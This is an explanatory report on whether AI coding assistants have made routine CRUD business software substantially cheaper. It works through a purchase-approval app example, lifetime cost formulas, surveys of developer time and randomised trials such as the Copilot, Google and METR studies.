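# Have AI Coding Assistants Made Routine Business Software Much Cheaper to Build?

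## What routine business software is and what its cost includes

Much of the software that organisations depend on is routine business software, whose main job is to keep records in a database and let people create, read, update and delete them through forms, lists and permissions. Programmers call these programs CRUD applications, after the initials of the four operations. Examples include programs for handling leave requests, customer files, stock lists and expense claims. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the code for such programs. Whether this has made them much cheaper depends a good deal on what counts as the program, which costs are included, and what it is compared with.

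### A purchase-request tool

A Microsoft training course builds a small example app, which employees of an imaginary organisation use to order a new coffee machine for the break room and get the order approved. An employee opens the app in a browser or on a phone, looks through the machines, compares a few and fills in an order form. Submitting the form creates a record, which is a row in a database table with fields such as the machine, the date and the approver. The app fills in the employee's manager as approver by default.

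The new row triggers the remaining steps. In Microsoft's *Exercise* on the approval step, the manager gets an email with options to approve or reject the order and add comments. The manager's answer changes the order's status in the table, and a second email tells the employee the result. In CRUD terms, the employee created a record, and the manager read and updated it. An employee who no longer wants the order might delete the record.

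A routine business application usually has a front end, which users see and click on, and a back end, which consists of the database and the rules that run on the server. Each user has a role, such as employee, manager or administrator, that determines what they can do. An administrator can view everybody's orders, for example, which an ordinary employee usually should not. The application also relies on outside services such as email, card payments and the company's login directory. Deployment means installing the program and its database on a server that the staff can reach, with a web address and working logins, and doing so again for each new version.

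*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems build whole web applications, puts this kind of program in its own category, the "enterprise tool". A business may build such a tool for itself instead of buying one, and the tool often has several roles or a hierarchy of them. The paper's example is an app to track and approve procurement requests.

### The routine part and the rest

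Building the screens staff use to manage records is "always the same", according to *The Django Book*, a guide to a popular web framework. A framework is ready-made code that supplies the common structure of an application and leaves the programmer to fill in the particulars. For each table, you log users in, show them forms and check what they typed. Django generates these screens automatically from a description of the data. Ruby on Rails, another framework, does something similar with a typed command. The example in Ruby on Rails' *The Rails Command Line* is a table of video-game high scores. The programmer types one line that names the record and its two fields, and Rails writes fifteen files: the database change, the pages for listing, viewing, adding and editing scores, the code that connects them, and tests. Both frameworks date from the mid-2000s, so the most mechanical part of CRUD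 work took little effort well before LLMs, at least for people who used such tools.

The coffee-machine app needs more than generated screens, though. Django's developers recommend their automatic admin site only as an internal management tool for trusted users, and suggest that anyone who needs a more process-centred interface should probably write their own pages. Approval is a process, so this advice applies to the purchase tool. O'Reilly's *Generating a Resource Scaffold*, an older Rails tutorial, similarly warns that a scaffold is a head start and not a production application, because generators that try to do everything often cause ugly complications when you extend the app.

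The harder work usually comes from the organisation itself. Fowler (2014), in *Enterprise Application*, draws on his book about designing business systems to describe what they tend to have in common. The data generally outlive the program and are worth more. A new application has to exchange information with older ones, which many different teams wrote over decades in whatever technology they had. Two departments may use one word for different things, so that a "customer" in sales is not quite a "customer" in technical support. The business rules, which Fowler calls business "illogic", include many strange conditions, each of which exists because a salesman once closed a deal by offering a special exception. No one can work these out from the order form, so somebody has to ask about them.

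The *Purchase Requisition App*, a finished product for sale on Microsoft's AppSource marketplace, offers several currencies and sites, sequential or hierarchical approval, and a spending limit for each employee that determines whether a request needs a person's approval. These are common requirements that a programmer will have met before, but the limits and exceptions differ from firm to firm.

Outside services add another kind of difficulty. Tran and colleagues required email, payments or both in 28 of their 100 applications, partly because these are hard in ways that pure CRUD apps are not. For example, a payment company's confirmation may arrive later and separately, and the app's records then have to match the company's. The services ran in test mode and every application was built from scratch, so none had to connect to an existing system, such as a twenty-year-old accounting system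 that defines a customer differently.

### Three generations of AI tools

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, sort AI programming tools into three generations. Autocomplete assistants came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. They suggest the next lines of code as a person writes the program. Coding agents, which take a task and write, run and correct code over many steps, became available in early 2025. At first they mostly worked beside a developer. The agent finds its way around the existing code, changes several files and runs the tests, while the developer watches, approves or rejects the changes, and remains responsible for them.

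Agents that work alone followed within months. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. A developer assigns it a task, and the agent works on a remote machine and submits a pull request, a bundle of code changes for others to review before it joins the shared code. The distinction between agents that work alone and those that work alongside a developer has since become less clear, because tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code do both.

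Each generation of coding assistants takes over more of the steps. In Demirer and colleagues' model, autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code, while an agent working alone can do everything up to and including the pull request. Humans still do the last steps in the model, assembling the project and putting out a release (a packaged version that users can get). This describes the tools as of May 2026, and later agents may well go further.

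They also leave out app builders for people who do not program, which may matter more for routine business software than any of the others. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) explains that builders such as Lovable and Replit combine a code editor, a conversation with an AI and a running copy of the app in one browser window, and produce both the front end and the back end. ("Vibe coding" means describing what you want in plain language and leaving the code to the AI.) Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, argues that people in marketing, finance or HR who have a problem should build the software for it themselves. *“We’re way past vibes,” says Lovable’s Anton Osika* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Lovable reached $200 million in annual recurring revenue in less than a year and then tripled it in nine months, and that 300 McDonald's restaurants in the Nordic countries use a tool built on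 it. These figures are good evidence that people want to build software this way, but they don't show what a finished application costs them.

Microsoft (2025) moved in the same direction when it launched App Builder inside its Copilot assistant, with "no database setup required". In January 2026 it still described the apps as "lightweight" and offered the feature only in a preview programme. By September 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft adds native app building to Copilot Studio*, the company was adding app building to Copilot Studio, its more serious business product, and tying the apps to its identity system. The link to the identity system matters for cost because logins and permissions are among the things amateur builders are least likely to get right.

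### What the cost includes

The cost of an application over its life is roughly:

total cost = hourly rate × (hours specifying + building + reviewing + repairing + maintaining) + AI charges + hosting

Specifying means working out what the tool should do, including who approves an order when the manager is on holiday. Building means writing the code or getting an AI to write it. Someone then reviews the result by reading the code and trying the tool, and fixes any faults. Maintenance covers all the work after staff start using the tool, such as fixing bugs, installing security updates and changing a spending limit. AI charges are subscriptions or usage fees. Hosting covers servers, the database and, on some platforms, a licence. The database behind the coffee-machine app, for example, needs a premium licence.

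The hourly rate depends on who does the work. When a finance manager builds the purchase tool in Lovable, the manager's hours replace a programmer's and are still part of the cost. A firm that counts only programmers' time will leave them out and record a cost close to zero.

A cost estimate can also cover only one term. Tran and colleagues count only the charge for using the AI model to generate the application, which is sensible for comparing models but leaves out the time human reviewers had already spent going over each specification twice. AI speeds up some of the hours in the brackets much more than others, so the hours it speeds up least limit the total saving.

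A narrower and often more practical figure is the cost per accepted application, which includes all labour, AI and other costs until the application passes an agreed acceptance test. The test lists what the application must do, such as preventing managers from approving their own orders. Maintenance costs come later and need separate accounting.

### Four claims that sound alike

When someone says that AI has made software cheaper, they may mean any of these:

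- Code is cheaper. A programmer finishes a given piece of programming in less time.
- A first version is cheaper. Less money buys a running application that does what its description asks.
- A delivered and maintained application is cheaper. The whole formula comes to less, for as long as people use the thing.
- The buyer pays less.

People shift between these claims without noticing, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Tran and colleagues test first versions. They note that an application can pass their tests without being secure or easy to maintain, and they told the AI models that the deployment files did not have to be "production-ready". A low figure on such a test would support the second claim and leave the third open. It would be even weaker evidence about the buyer's price, because a software company whose costs fall by half can keep the difference, at least until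 a competitor undercuts it. Prices of different programs are also hard to compare without a measure of size, such as function points, which count what software does for its user.

### Cheaper than what?

Without AI, most programmers would build the purchase tool with a framework rather than write it by hand. Comparing AI with hand-coding is the obvious choice, but it is also the comparison that most favors AI.

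A firm might also build the software without a programmer. Low-code tools let people assemble an application from ready-made parts with little or no code, and Microsoft wrote its coffee-machine course for an organisation that has no developers. Reskilll's *Hands-on Lab 2*, part of a course for the Asian Development Bank, gives participants 60 minutes to build a request-approval app with linked tables for requests and approvers, screens for both sides, and rules that route a request according to its amount. That is very nearly the whole purchase tool. The hour understates the work involved, because the course had already decided what the app should do, a mentor led the session, and there was about 45 minutes of reading to go with it. But if building takes an hour, faster building cannot save much.

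A firm could also buy a subscription, but the fee is only part of the cost. According to Software Memories' *Enterprise application software*, the firm also pays for the underlying technology, employee training and IT staff time, and having the vendor run the software removes only some of these costs. Sometimes the firm also has to change how it works to suit the product.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much these costs matter. An hour of work costs $100. Specifying takes 20 hours, reviewing 10 and repairing 20, and building takes 100 hours by hand or 50 with a framework. With a coding agent, building drops to 10 hours, reviewing doubles to 20, and the AI costs $200. Each version then needs 40 hours of maintenance and $600 of hosting a year. Subscribing to existing software instead costs $10 a month for each of 40 users, plus 20 hours of setup and training.

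| Way of getting the tool | Cost until it is accepted | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer, by hand | $15,000 | $28,800 |
| Programmer with a framework | $10,000 | $23,800 |
| Programmer with a coding agent | $7,200 | $21,000 |
| Subscription | $2,000 | $16,400 |

Here, "substantially cheaper" means costing at most half as much for the same accepted result. This threshold is a choice, and a saving of 30 per cent is still worth having. In the table, the agent saves 52 per cent of the cost to acceptance compared with a programmer working by hand, which meets the threshold, but only 28 per cent compared with the framework. Over three years, the savings shrink to 27 and 12 per cent, and the subscription is cheaper than the agent. With 400 users instead of 40, the subscription would be by far the most expensive option. These estimates are based on the assumptions that an agent's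 code costs as much to maintain as a programmer's and that agents don't help with maintenance. Either assumption could be badly wrong.

Many small tools do jobs that, before AI, a firm would have handled with a shared spreadsheet and emails rather than any of these options, because the work was not worth a programmer's time. These tools would not otherwise have been built, so any saving is measured against a programmer's bill that the firm would never have paid. A study that looks only at software that programmers would have built anyway will miss them.

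## How much of the work is routine, and what faster coding can save

In the invented purchase-tool example, a programmer working by hand spent 100 of the 150 hours on building. Professional developers report spending a much smaller share of their time on coding. If the same were true of routine business applications, most of the cost would remain even if coding became very fast.

Figures on how much time developers spend coding don't show how much of the code is routine, though people arguing about AI and software costs often quote them as if they did. One developer might write code for an hour a day, all of it routine, while another writes code all day and rarely does the same thing twice.

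### How developers spend their time

Before the pandemic, Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers about their workdays for *Today was a Good Day*. On a typical day, coding took 17 per cent of their time, fixing bugs 14 per cent, testing 8 per cent, meetings 15 per cent and email 10 per cent. In a 2019 Microsoft Research podcast, Tom Zimmermann, one of the researchers, said developers spent 96 minutes writing code on a good day and 66 on a bad one.

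Microsoft is one very large company, but Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021), in *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked 192 engineers from more than 190 organisations about the same list of activities. On average, coding took 18 per cent of their time in April 2020 and 20 per cent two weeks later. The spread was about as large as the averages, so some engineers hardly coded at all while others coded for much of the day.

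The lowest survey figure comes from *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about their previous five working days. They spent about 11 per cent of their time coding and wanted to spend 20 per cent. The survey divided work into sixteen activities and counted refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does), debugging and writing tests separately from coding new features, which lowers the coding figure. Only 8 per cent of those invited answered, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push at the time.

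All of these are people's own estimates. Software.com's *Global Code Time Report* instead uses activity in developers' code editors. The median developer in its data codes for 52 minutes a day, and reading code, reviewing and similar work in the editor add an estimated 41 minutes. Coding therefore takes up 11 per cent of an eight-hour day, and all work in the editor takes up 19 per cent.

Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026), in *EngThrive*, a Microsoft paper on measuring productivity, summarise earlier research as showing that developers spend 15 per cent of their time writing new code, or 25 to 30 per cent including testing and debugging. The highest figures come from a small field study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), in which 21 developers estimated their hours in a regular week.

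| Source | Who | Writing code | With testing and debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 5,971 responses, Microsoft | 17% | 39% |
| Russo and colleagues | 192 engineers, many firms | 18–20% | 39–42% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 484 developers, Microsoft | 11% | 20%, leaving out tests |
| Houck and colleagues | Summary of earlier research | 15% | 25–30% |
| *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* | 21 developers | 29% | 53% |

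Press reports often put the share of working time that developers spend on coding at 16 per cent. The figure comes from a 2024 survey by the market researcher IDC, which Danshyna (2025) summarises in *Developers spend only 16% of their working time on coding*. Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* gives the same figure without a source, so it may well come from the same survey.

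The year of a survey also matters. Older surveys are the better baseline for estimating what AI can save, because they show the share of time that coding took before AI. If coding takes 30 per cent of the work and becomes five times faster, its share falls to about 8 per cent, and a survey taken then would make coding look unimportant. Coding's share has probably started to fall. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed the same developers twice, and by the second round 82 per cent reported spending less time writing code with an AI assistant, while 2 per cent reported spending more.

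### Where "25 to 35 per cent" comes from

Articles about AI coding often state that writing and testing code makes up 25 to 35 per cent of the software lifecycle. The number comes from *Technology Report 2025* (2025), by the consulting firm Bain & Company, where the text describes it as a share of the time from initial idea to product launch. But the chart beside the text includes maintenance, production support and performance reviews, which are not steps towards a launch. The chart looks more like a breakdown of how engineering staff spend their working hours.

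Bain based the chart on surveys of companies that sell software by subscription, with developer teams of roughly 2,000 to 20,000 people, and does not say how many teams answered. In the chart, working out problems and requirements takes 20 to 35 per cent; rework, launch and maintenance take 25 to 40 per cent; and meetings, mentoring and administration take 10 to 35 per cent.

A year earlier, Bain's *Beyond Code Generation* (2024) reported that developers spent "about half their time" writing and testing code. It seems unlikely that this share fell by a third or more in a year. Bain doesn't explain the drop, and a change in the question or the categories could easily account for it.

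The figure's meaning also changes as people repeat it. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* describes it as a share of the "total software development lifecycle" and puts code review in the rest, whereas Bain's chart includes code review in the 25 to 35 per cent.

The figure is plausible as a rough share of staff time at very large software companies, and it is in line with the surveys above. But it is weak evidence about a purchase-request tool that one person builds for 40 colleagues.

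### How much of the programming is routine

None of these surveys asked developers whether the code they wrote was routine. They sort work by activity, so a standard order form and a new scheduling algorithm both count as coding. The only evidence on how much of the work is routine is therefore indirect.

Houck and colleagues consider AI tools exceptionally good at small, repetitive tasks, such as boilerplate (standard code that many programs need in nearly the same form) and routine refactoring, and less helpful with complex and novel ones. They don't say what share of the work each kind makes up. Microsoft divides its engineers' time into innovation, keeping existing systems running, and overhead, but these categories sort work by its purpose, not by how routine it is. Innovation would include building a plain order form for a new product but exclude fixing a very difficult bug in an old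 one.

The evidence is somewhat better on how programmers split their time between new software and existing code. The Microsoft developers in the older survey spent nearly as much time fixing bugs as coding, and Bain's chart shows rework, launch and maintenance taking at least as much time as development and testing. So studies in which people or AI systems build something from scratch cover only part of what programmers do, even if it is the part that matters most for a first version.

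In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' AI use, the engineers described much of their use of coding agents as work outside their usual tasks: code they didn't know, jobs they would otherwise have put off, and exploration. A log of their requests would therefore not be a fair sample of the work they did before AI, or a good guide to how much of it was routine. Some of the benefit is also extra work that gets done, which doesn't reduce the cost of the old work.

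Most of the code in a CRUD application is probably routine, but that doesn't mean it accounts for most of the cost. Counting files or lines would exaggerate the routine share of the cost, because the fifteen files that Rails generates take the programmer only a few seconds. None of the sources here gives a reliable figure for that share, and anyone who quotes a figure for routine work should say what it is a share of.

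### Essential and accidental difficulty

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* that making coding easier can save only a limited amount of work. He divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which come from the problem itself, and accidental (roughly, "incidental") ones, which come from the tools and languages people use to express a solution. In the purchase tool, writing the code for the order form is accidental work, while deciding who approves an order when the manager is on holiday is essential work that would remain even if code cost nothing.

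Brooks then pointed out that removing all accidental work cannot make programmers ten times as productive unless that work makes up more than nine tenths of the total. He thought that earlier advances, such as high-level programming languages, had already removed much of it, so no single new tool was likely to bring a tenfold gain within a decade.

*Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on giving AI agents the knowledge they need inside companies, argues that a model learns from its training how company processes usually work, but not a particular firm's rules, such as which checks a change must pass before it goes live. The agent therefore guesses and fails, and a person has to spend time correcting it before it tries again. The paper doesn't measure how many hours this takes.

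Brooks's argument seems weaker, however, for routine software than for most other kinds. A purchase-approval application is routine in large part because thousands of firms have needed one and much of the thinking has been done before. An AI model can therefore propose a sensible set of roles and limits that a manager only has to correct. The firm's own exceptions, Fowler's "illogic", remain, and there can be few or many of them. Brooks also pointed out that the most radical way to avoid the cost of building software is to buy it, and buying is still a strong alternative for this kind of tool.

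### The most that faster coding can save

Brooks's point can be turned into a formula. Suppose an application costs C, and coding accounts for a share s of that cost. Coding costs sC and everything else costs (1 − s)C. If coding becomes k times faster and nothing else changes, coding costs sC/k. The saving is sC − sC/k, so as a share of the original cost:

saving = s(1 − 1/k)

With s = 0.3 and k = 5, the saving is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent. With s = 0.6 and the same k, it is 48 per cent. This is Amdahl's law from computer engineering, which describes the limit on how much a faster part can speed up a whole machine.

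| Coding's share of cost (s) | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.5% | 12% | 15% |
| 30% | 15% | 24% | 30% |
| 60% | 30% | 48% | 60% |

Faster coding can never save more than s, coding's share of the cost. If that share is less than half, no tool can halve the cost by speeding up coding alone. If it is 60 per cent, coding has to become six times faster to halve the cost. Bain's 2024 report applied the same reasoning to developers' time, where a 30 per cent improvement on half of the work saves 15 per cent overall. Houck and colleagues use it to answer managers who hear that AI cut the time for a coding task by 56 per cent and expect 50 per cent more work from their teams. If coding takes 15 per cent of the day, a 56 per cent cut in coding time saves about 8 per cent of the day.

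AI charges and any extra time people spend reviewing code they didn't write reduce the savings. For the purchase tool, building by hand took two thirds of the hours. AI made that part ten times faster, which saves 60 per cent. Ten extra hours of review reduce the saving by 7 points and AI charges reduce it by 1, leaving the 52 per cent in the earlier table. For a programmer using a framework, building was half of the work and AI made it five times faster. That saves 40 per cent, or 28 per cent after the same review time and AI charges.

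The formula treats the other work as fixed, but that work might shrink or grow. If one developer with an agent can do the work of three, the meetings between the three disappear as well. But a company that produces code faster may need to make more decisions about what to build. Bain's 2026 report, quoted in iStart's *AI coding runs into real-world limits*, warns that delivering code "five times faster" isn't enough unless the business side and operations keep up.

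### Why a small application may have a higher share

Much of a Microsoft developer's week is not tied to any one application. Meyer and colleagues found that, on a typical day, developers spend 48 per cent of their time on coding, bug fixing, testing, code review, specification and documentation. The other 52 per cent goes to meetings, email, interruptions, breaks, helping colleagues and similar activities.

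Someone who builds a small tool alone can skip most of that 52 per cent. Without any of it, coding's share of the time rises from 17 to 35 per cent, and the combined share of coding, bug fixing and testing rises from 39 to 81 per cent. An s of 0.6 lies between 35 and 81 per cent, so it is a reasonable guess for a small application, particularly if the agent does some of the testing and fixing.

The 81 per cent is probably too high. Specification took only 3 per cent of these developers' time, most likely because other people at Microsoft, such as product managers, did much of it. A person building alone has to do all of it or have the users do it. The value of s is also lower if the alternative is a framework.

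### When one kind of work holds back another

The simple formula also assumes that every application needs a set amount of each kind of work. Economists have a more flexible version, a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, extra code can make up for a shortage of review, but if it is close to zero, extra code is of little use without more review.

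Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain of six layers, from lines of code up to releases. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with fresh effort, such as reviewing or assembling. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by A while the effort in the next layer stays the same. That layer's output then grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of code, that is, how strongly output responds to a little more of it. From activity records on the code-sharing site GitHub, Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25. Take that value and give code and later effort equal weights, so θ = 0.5:

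1. ρ = (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, so the formula becomes [0.5 × A^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3).
2. As A grows without limit, A^(−3) shrinks to zero, and only 0.5 remains in the brackets.
3. 0.5^(−1/3) is the cube root of 2, or about 1.26.

Unlimited free code therefore raises output by only about 26 per cent, and just doubling the amount of code raises it by 21 per cent. If the result has to pass through another layer with the same values, the 26 per cent gain falls to 10 per cent. Economists call this a weak-link model because the stage that AI doesn't improve limits total output.

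AI could save more than the 26 per cent figure suggests, because the calculation holds the hours spent on later work fixed. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would move their effort around, but leave this out because the full problem has no neat solution. It isn't hard to solve for a single layer. If a team spends half its hours on coding, and AI lets it move all of them to the later work, that work doubles. With unlimited code, output then doubles on top of the 26 per cent gain, to about 2.5 times its old level, and the cost per unit falls by 60 per cent.

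So the same elasticity is consistent with a small saving and a very large one. The 60 per cent figure is above the simple formula's limit of 50 because code can replace a little of the later work, for example when automated tests replace some checking by hand. The saving a firm gets depends on what it does with the freed time. If it wastes the time, the same spending buys 26 per cent more output, and the cost per unit falls by 21 per cent. Bain's 2025 report found that teams using AI assistants often didn't redirect the time they saved to higher-value work. A freelancer who charges by the hour and stops work early avoids this problem, because the client doesn't pay for the hours saved.

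### Agents that do more than write code

One can object that these limits apply to tools that only write code. Coding agents also run tests and fix what fails, and some can review code and deploy it. This raises s, because AI can then speed up more of the work. In the solo version of the Microsoft day, coding, bug fixing, testing, review and documentation make up 94 per cent of the time. If all of these became five times faster, the saving would be 75 per cent. The weak-link model also implies larger savings, because a gain near the end of the chain passes through fewer layers and so shrinks less.

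It is less clear how far this has gone. *The End of Code Review* (2026) puts human review at 10 to 15 per cent of working hours in large organisations and argues that it is no longer worthwhile, because agents now catch most of what a reviewer would. The passage gives no measurements to show that review has stopped being worthwhile. It also calls agents' reviews deterministic, which is doubtful, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

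In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, reviewing was the only one of six activities that developers rated as taking more time with AI. It averaged 3.15, slightly above the 3 that means no change, while writing code averaged 1.93. These ratings suggest that extra review offsets only a little of the time saved. But the ratings don't measure hours, and they come from people using assistants, who may have followed the code as it was written. Checking a whole application that an agent built alone could take longer.

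Agents also create new work. Purna Doddapaneni, who co-wrote Bain's 2025 article on software development, told CIO Dive that people now spend their time managing AI output and setting up guardrails, and that the old sequence of steps is disappearing. Setting up those guardrails might not be worth it for a single purchase tool, but a firm that builds fifty small tools can spread the cost over all of them.

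Cheap rebuilding may even reduce the essential work. Brooks recommended rapid prototypes because clients usually can't describe exactly what they want until they have tried something. When a new version costs a few dollars, the programmer can show the finance manager three approval screens in a morning and ask which is right, without writing a long specification first. This won't reveal every rule, and no one may think of the missing approver until the manager is away in August. The time the manager spends trying out versions also adds to the cost.

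With an agent, the purchase tool cost $7,200, including 20 hours of specifying and 20 of review. If trying out versions halved the specifying time, the cost would fall to $6,200, 38 per cent below the $10,000 it cost with the framework. If agents also brought review back to its old 10 hours, the saving would be 48 per cent.

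## Randomised trials with developers

The purchase-tool example assumed that a coding agent makes building five times faster than a framework alone. A randomised trial can replace this kind of guess with a measurement. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results. Trials with software developers have found effects ranging from 56 per cent less time with AI to 19 per cent more. Large differences in the people, tasks and tools probably explain much of the spread, and few of the tasks were much like building a purchase-request tool.

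### What randomising achieves

Suppose a firm lets its programmers choose whether to use a coding agent, and those who use it finish their tasks in half the time. The agent may be the reason, but these programmers may also have been faster to begin with, or they may have used the agent for simple forms and left the difficult bugs to colleagues. Distortions like these, caused by differences between the people or tasks in the two groups, are called selection effects. If a coin toss decides when the agent is used, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. A difference too large to be luck must then come from the AI.

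Chance always has some effect on a trial's results, so researchers usually report a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the range includes zero, the data are consistent with AI making no difference.

Researchers can randomise which developers use AI or which tasks are done with it. Trials that randomise developers often give everyone the same set task, which makes the comparison clean, but the result covers only one artificial job. If tasks are randomised instead, each developer does some of their own work with AI and some without. The work is real, and differences between people matter much less, so a small group of developers can be enough. However, the developers choose which tasks to put forward, and that choice can distort the result.

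Randomising doesn't show whether a result applies to other work, so the most useful trial for routine business software would have people build or change something with forms, database records and permissions in a standard framework.

### A toy web server

The best-known figure, a 56 per cent cut in coding time, comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and gave a random 45 of them access to GitHub Copilot, which was about to go on general sale. The task was to write a toy version of an HTTP server, a program that answers a browser's requests for web pages, in JavaScript. It didn't have to use a network, only to read a request as text and return the right reply, such as a file's contents or an error code. The programmers finished when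 their code passed twelve automatic tests, which they could see from the start. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, with more for finishing sooner.

The programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, so Copilot cut the time by 55.8 per cent, with a wide confidence interval of 21 to 89 per cent. The averages include only the 35 people in each group who finished, leaving out 10 with Copilot and 15 without. If those who gave up were the slowest, the true saving was probably a little larger.

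Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code in the AI's training data. The resemblance matters less for routine business software, because AI training data also includes a lot of code for order forms. But the toy server had no database, forms or permissions, and the trial's researchers had already written the full specification. The pay scheme did not reward tidy code. Most of the trial's researchers worked for GitHub, which makes Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft, so the team had an interest in the result.

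Other early experiments also found large gains on small tasks. *Dear Diary* (2024) describes one at ANZ Bank, where programmers with Copilot were about 42 per cent more productive on set exercises. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) summarises an evaluation of Copilot on CRUD operations written in Dart with the Flutter framework. Copilot cut effort by about 70 per cent on simple tasks and about 20 per cent on more complex ones. A second-hand summary is weak evidence, but the gap between the two figures is plausible because a simple create-or-delete screen is the most predictable part of an application.

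### Ordinary work at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three experiments with 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between 2022 and 2023, each company gave some randomly chosen developers Copilot before the rest. The researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week, treating each one as a finished task.

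Developers who used Copilot completed 26 per cent more tasks. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance, was 10 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 46 per cent. The estimates for the individual companies, 27 per cent at Microsoft, 18 per cent at Accenture and 54 per cent at the manufacturer, are even less certain, and only Microsoft's is clearly different from zero. Accenture builds business systems for clients, so its developers may well have done the work most relevant to this report, but chance alone could explain its result.

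One reason for the uncertainty is that many developers did not use the tool. Only 8.5 per cent of the Microsoft developers who could use Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and across the three companies 30 to 40 per cent of engineers never tried it. The researchers therefore had to estimate the effect of using Copilot from the effect of being offered it. For example, if half of the invited developers use the tool, and the invited group completes 13 per cent more pull requests than the uninvited group, then using it raised output by 26 per cent, assuming that the invitation had no effect on those who ignored it.

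Accenture started another experiment but abandoned it after a layoff affected 42 per cent of the participants. Cui and colleagues had to guess which of these developers had used Copilot, and with cautious assumptions they estimated that the tool reduced pull requests by 39 per cent. The standard error was nearly as large, so the result means little by itself. Including it lowers the combined estimate from 26 to 21 per cent.

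Developers who complete 26 per cent more tasks in the same time spend about 21 per cent less time on each, if the tasks stay the same size. Becker and colleagues point out that people with AI might split the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues expect each company's conventions to keep the size of pull requests fairly stable, which is reasonable for an autocomplete assistant but seems less safe for agents that submit their own. At Accenture, the share of code compilations that succeeded also fell by 17 per cent, so some of the extra output there may have been lower quality.

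### A logging service at Google

In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a set task closer to normal work than the toy server (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The engineers started with ten files containing 474 lines of code and had to add a service that stored messages from an imaginary product. This meant finding their way around unfamiliar code, updating several kinds of file, and building and testing the result. A random half could use three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new place, and a box for requesting changes in plain English.

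The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for seniority and how much each person usually codes, the researchers' best estimate is that AI cut the time by 21 per cent, with an interval from 40 per cent less time to 3 per cent more. The unadjusted difference between the groups is statistically significant by the usual test, but the adjusted estimate narrowly misses significance.

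Many business systems need a service like this, and the engineers had to extend existing code, as programmers in most firms do. But the task depended on Google's private tools and storage, so knowing them mattered more than it would for a standard web framework. The researchers acknowledge that they were evaluating their own team's tools.

### METR's slowdown

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found the opposite effect. They recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

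Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, earning $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor that included a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time.

In METR's trial, tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The raw difference was 34 per cent, but the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers corrected for this using the developers' advance estimates of how long each task would take.

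Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and review it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. The researchers examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the projects' size and how well the developers knew them. They warn against drawing strong conclusions about any single cause, because the sample was too small to test each one.

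The trial is weak evidence about building a new purchase-request tool, because such a tool is small and no developer has five years' experience with its code. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. The trial may be better evidence about changing a large, old business system, where some of the rules are known only to the people who maintain it.

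### What developers believed

In the METR trial, AI increased the time developers took by 19 per cent on average. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 per cent cut and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

Developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed because they do each task only once and never see how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer than others, so they seem to have misjudged the AI more than the tasks. The measured times were also reported by the developers themselves, and the slowdown shows up only when the randomised tasks are compared.

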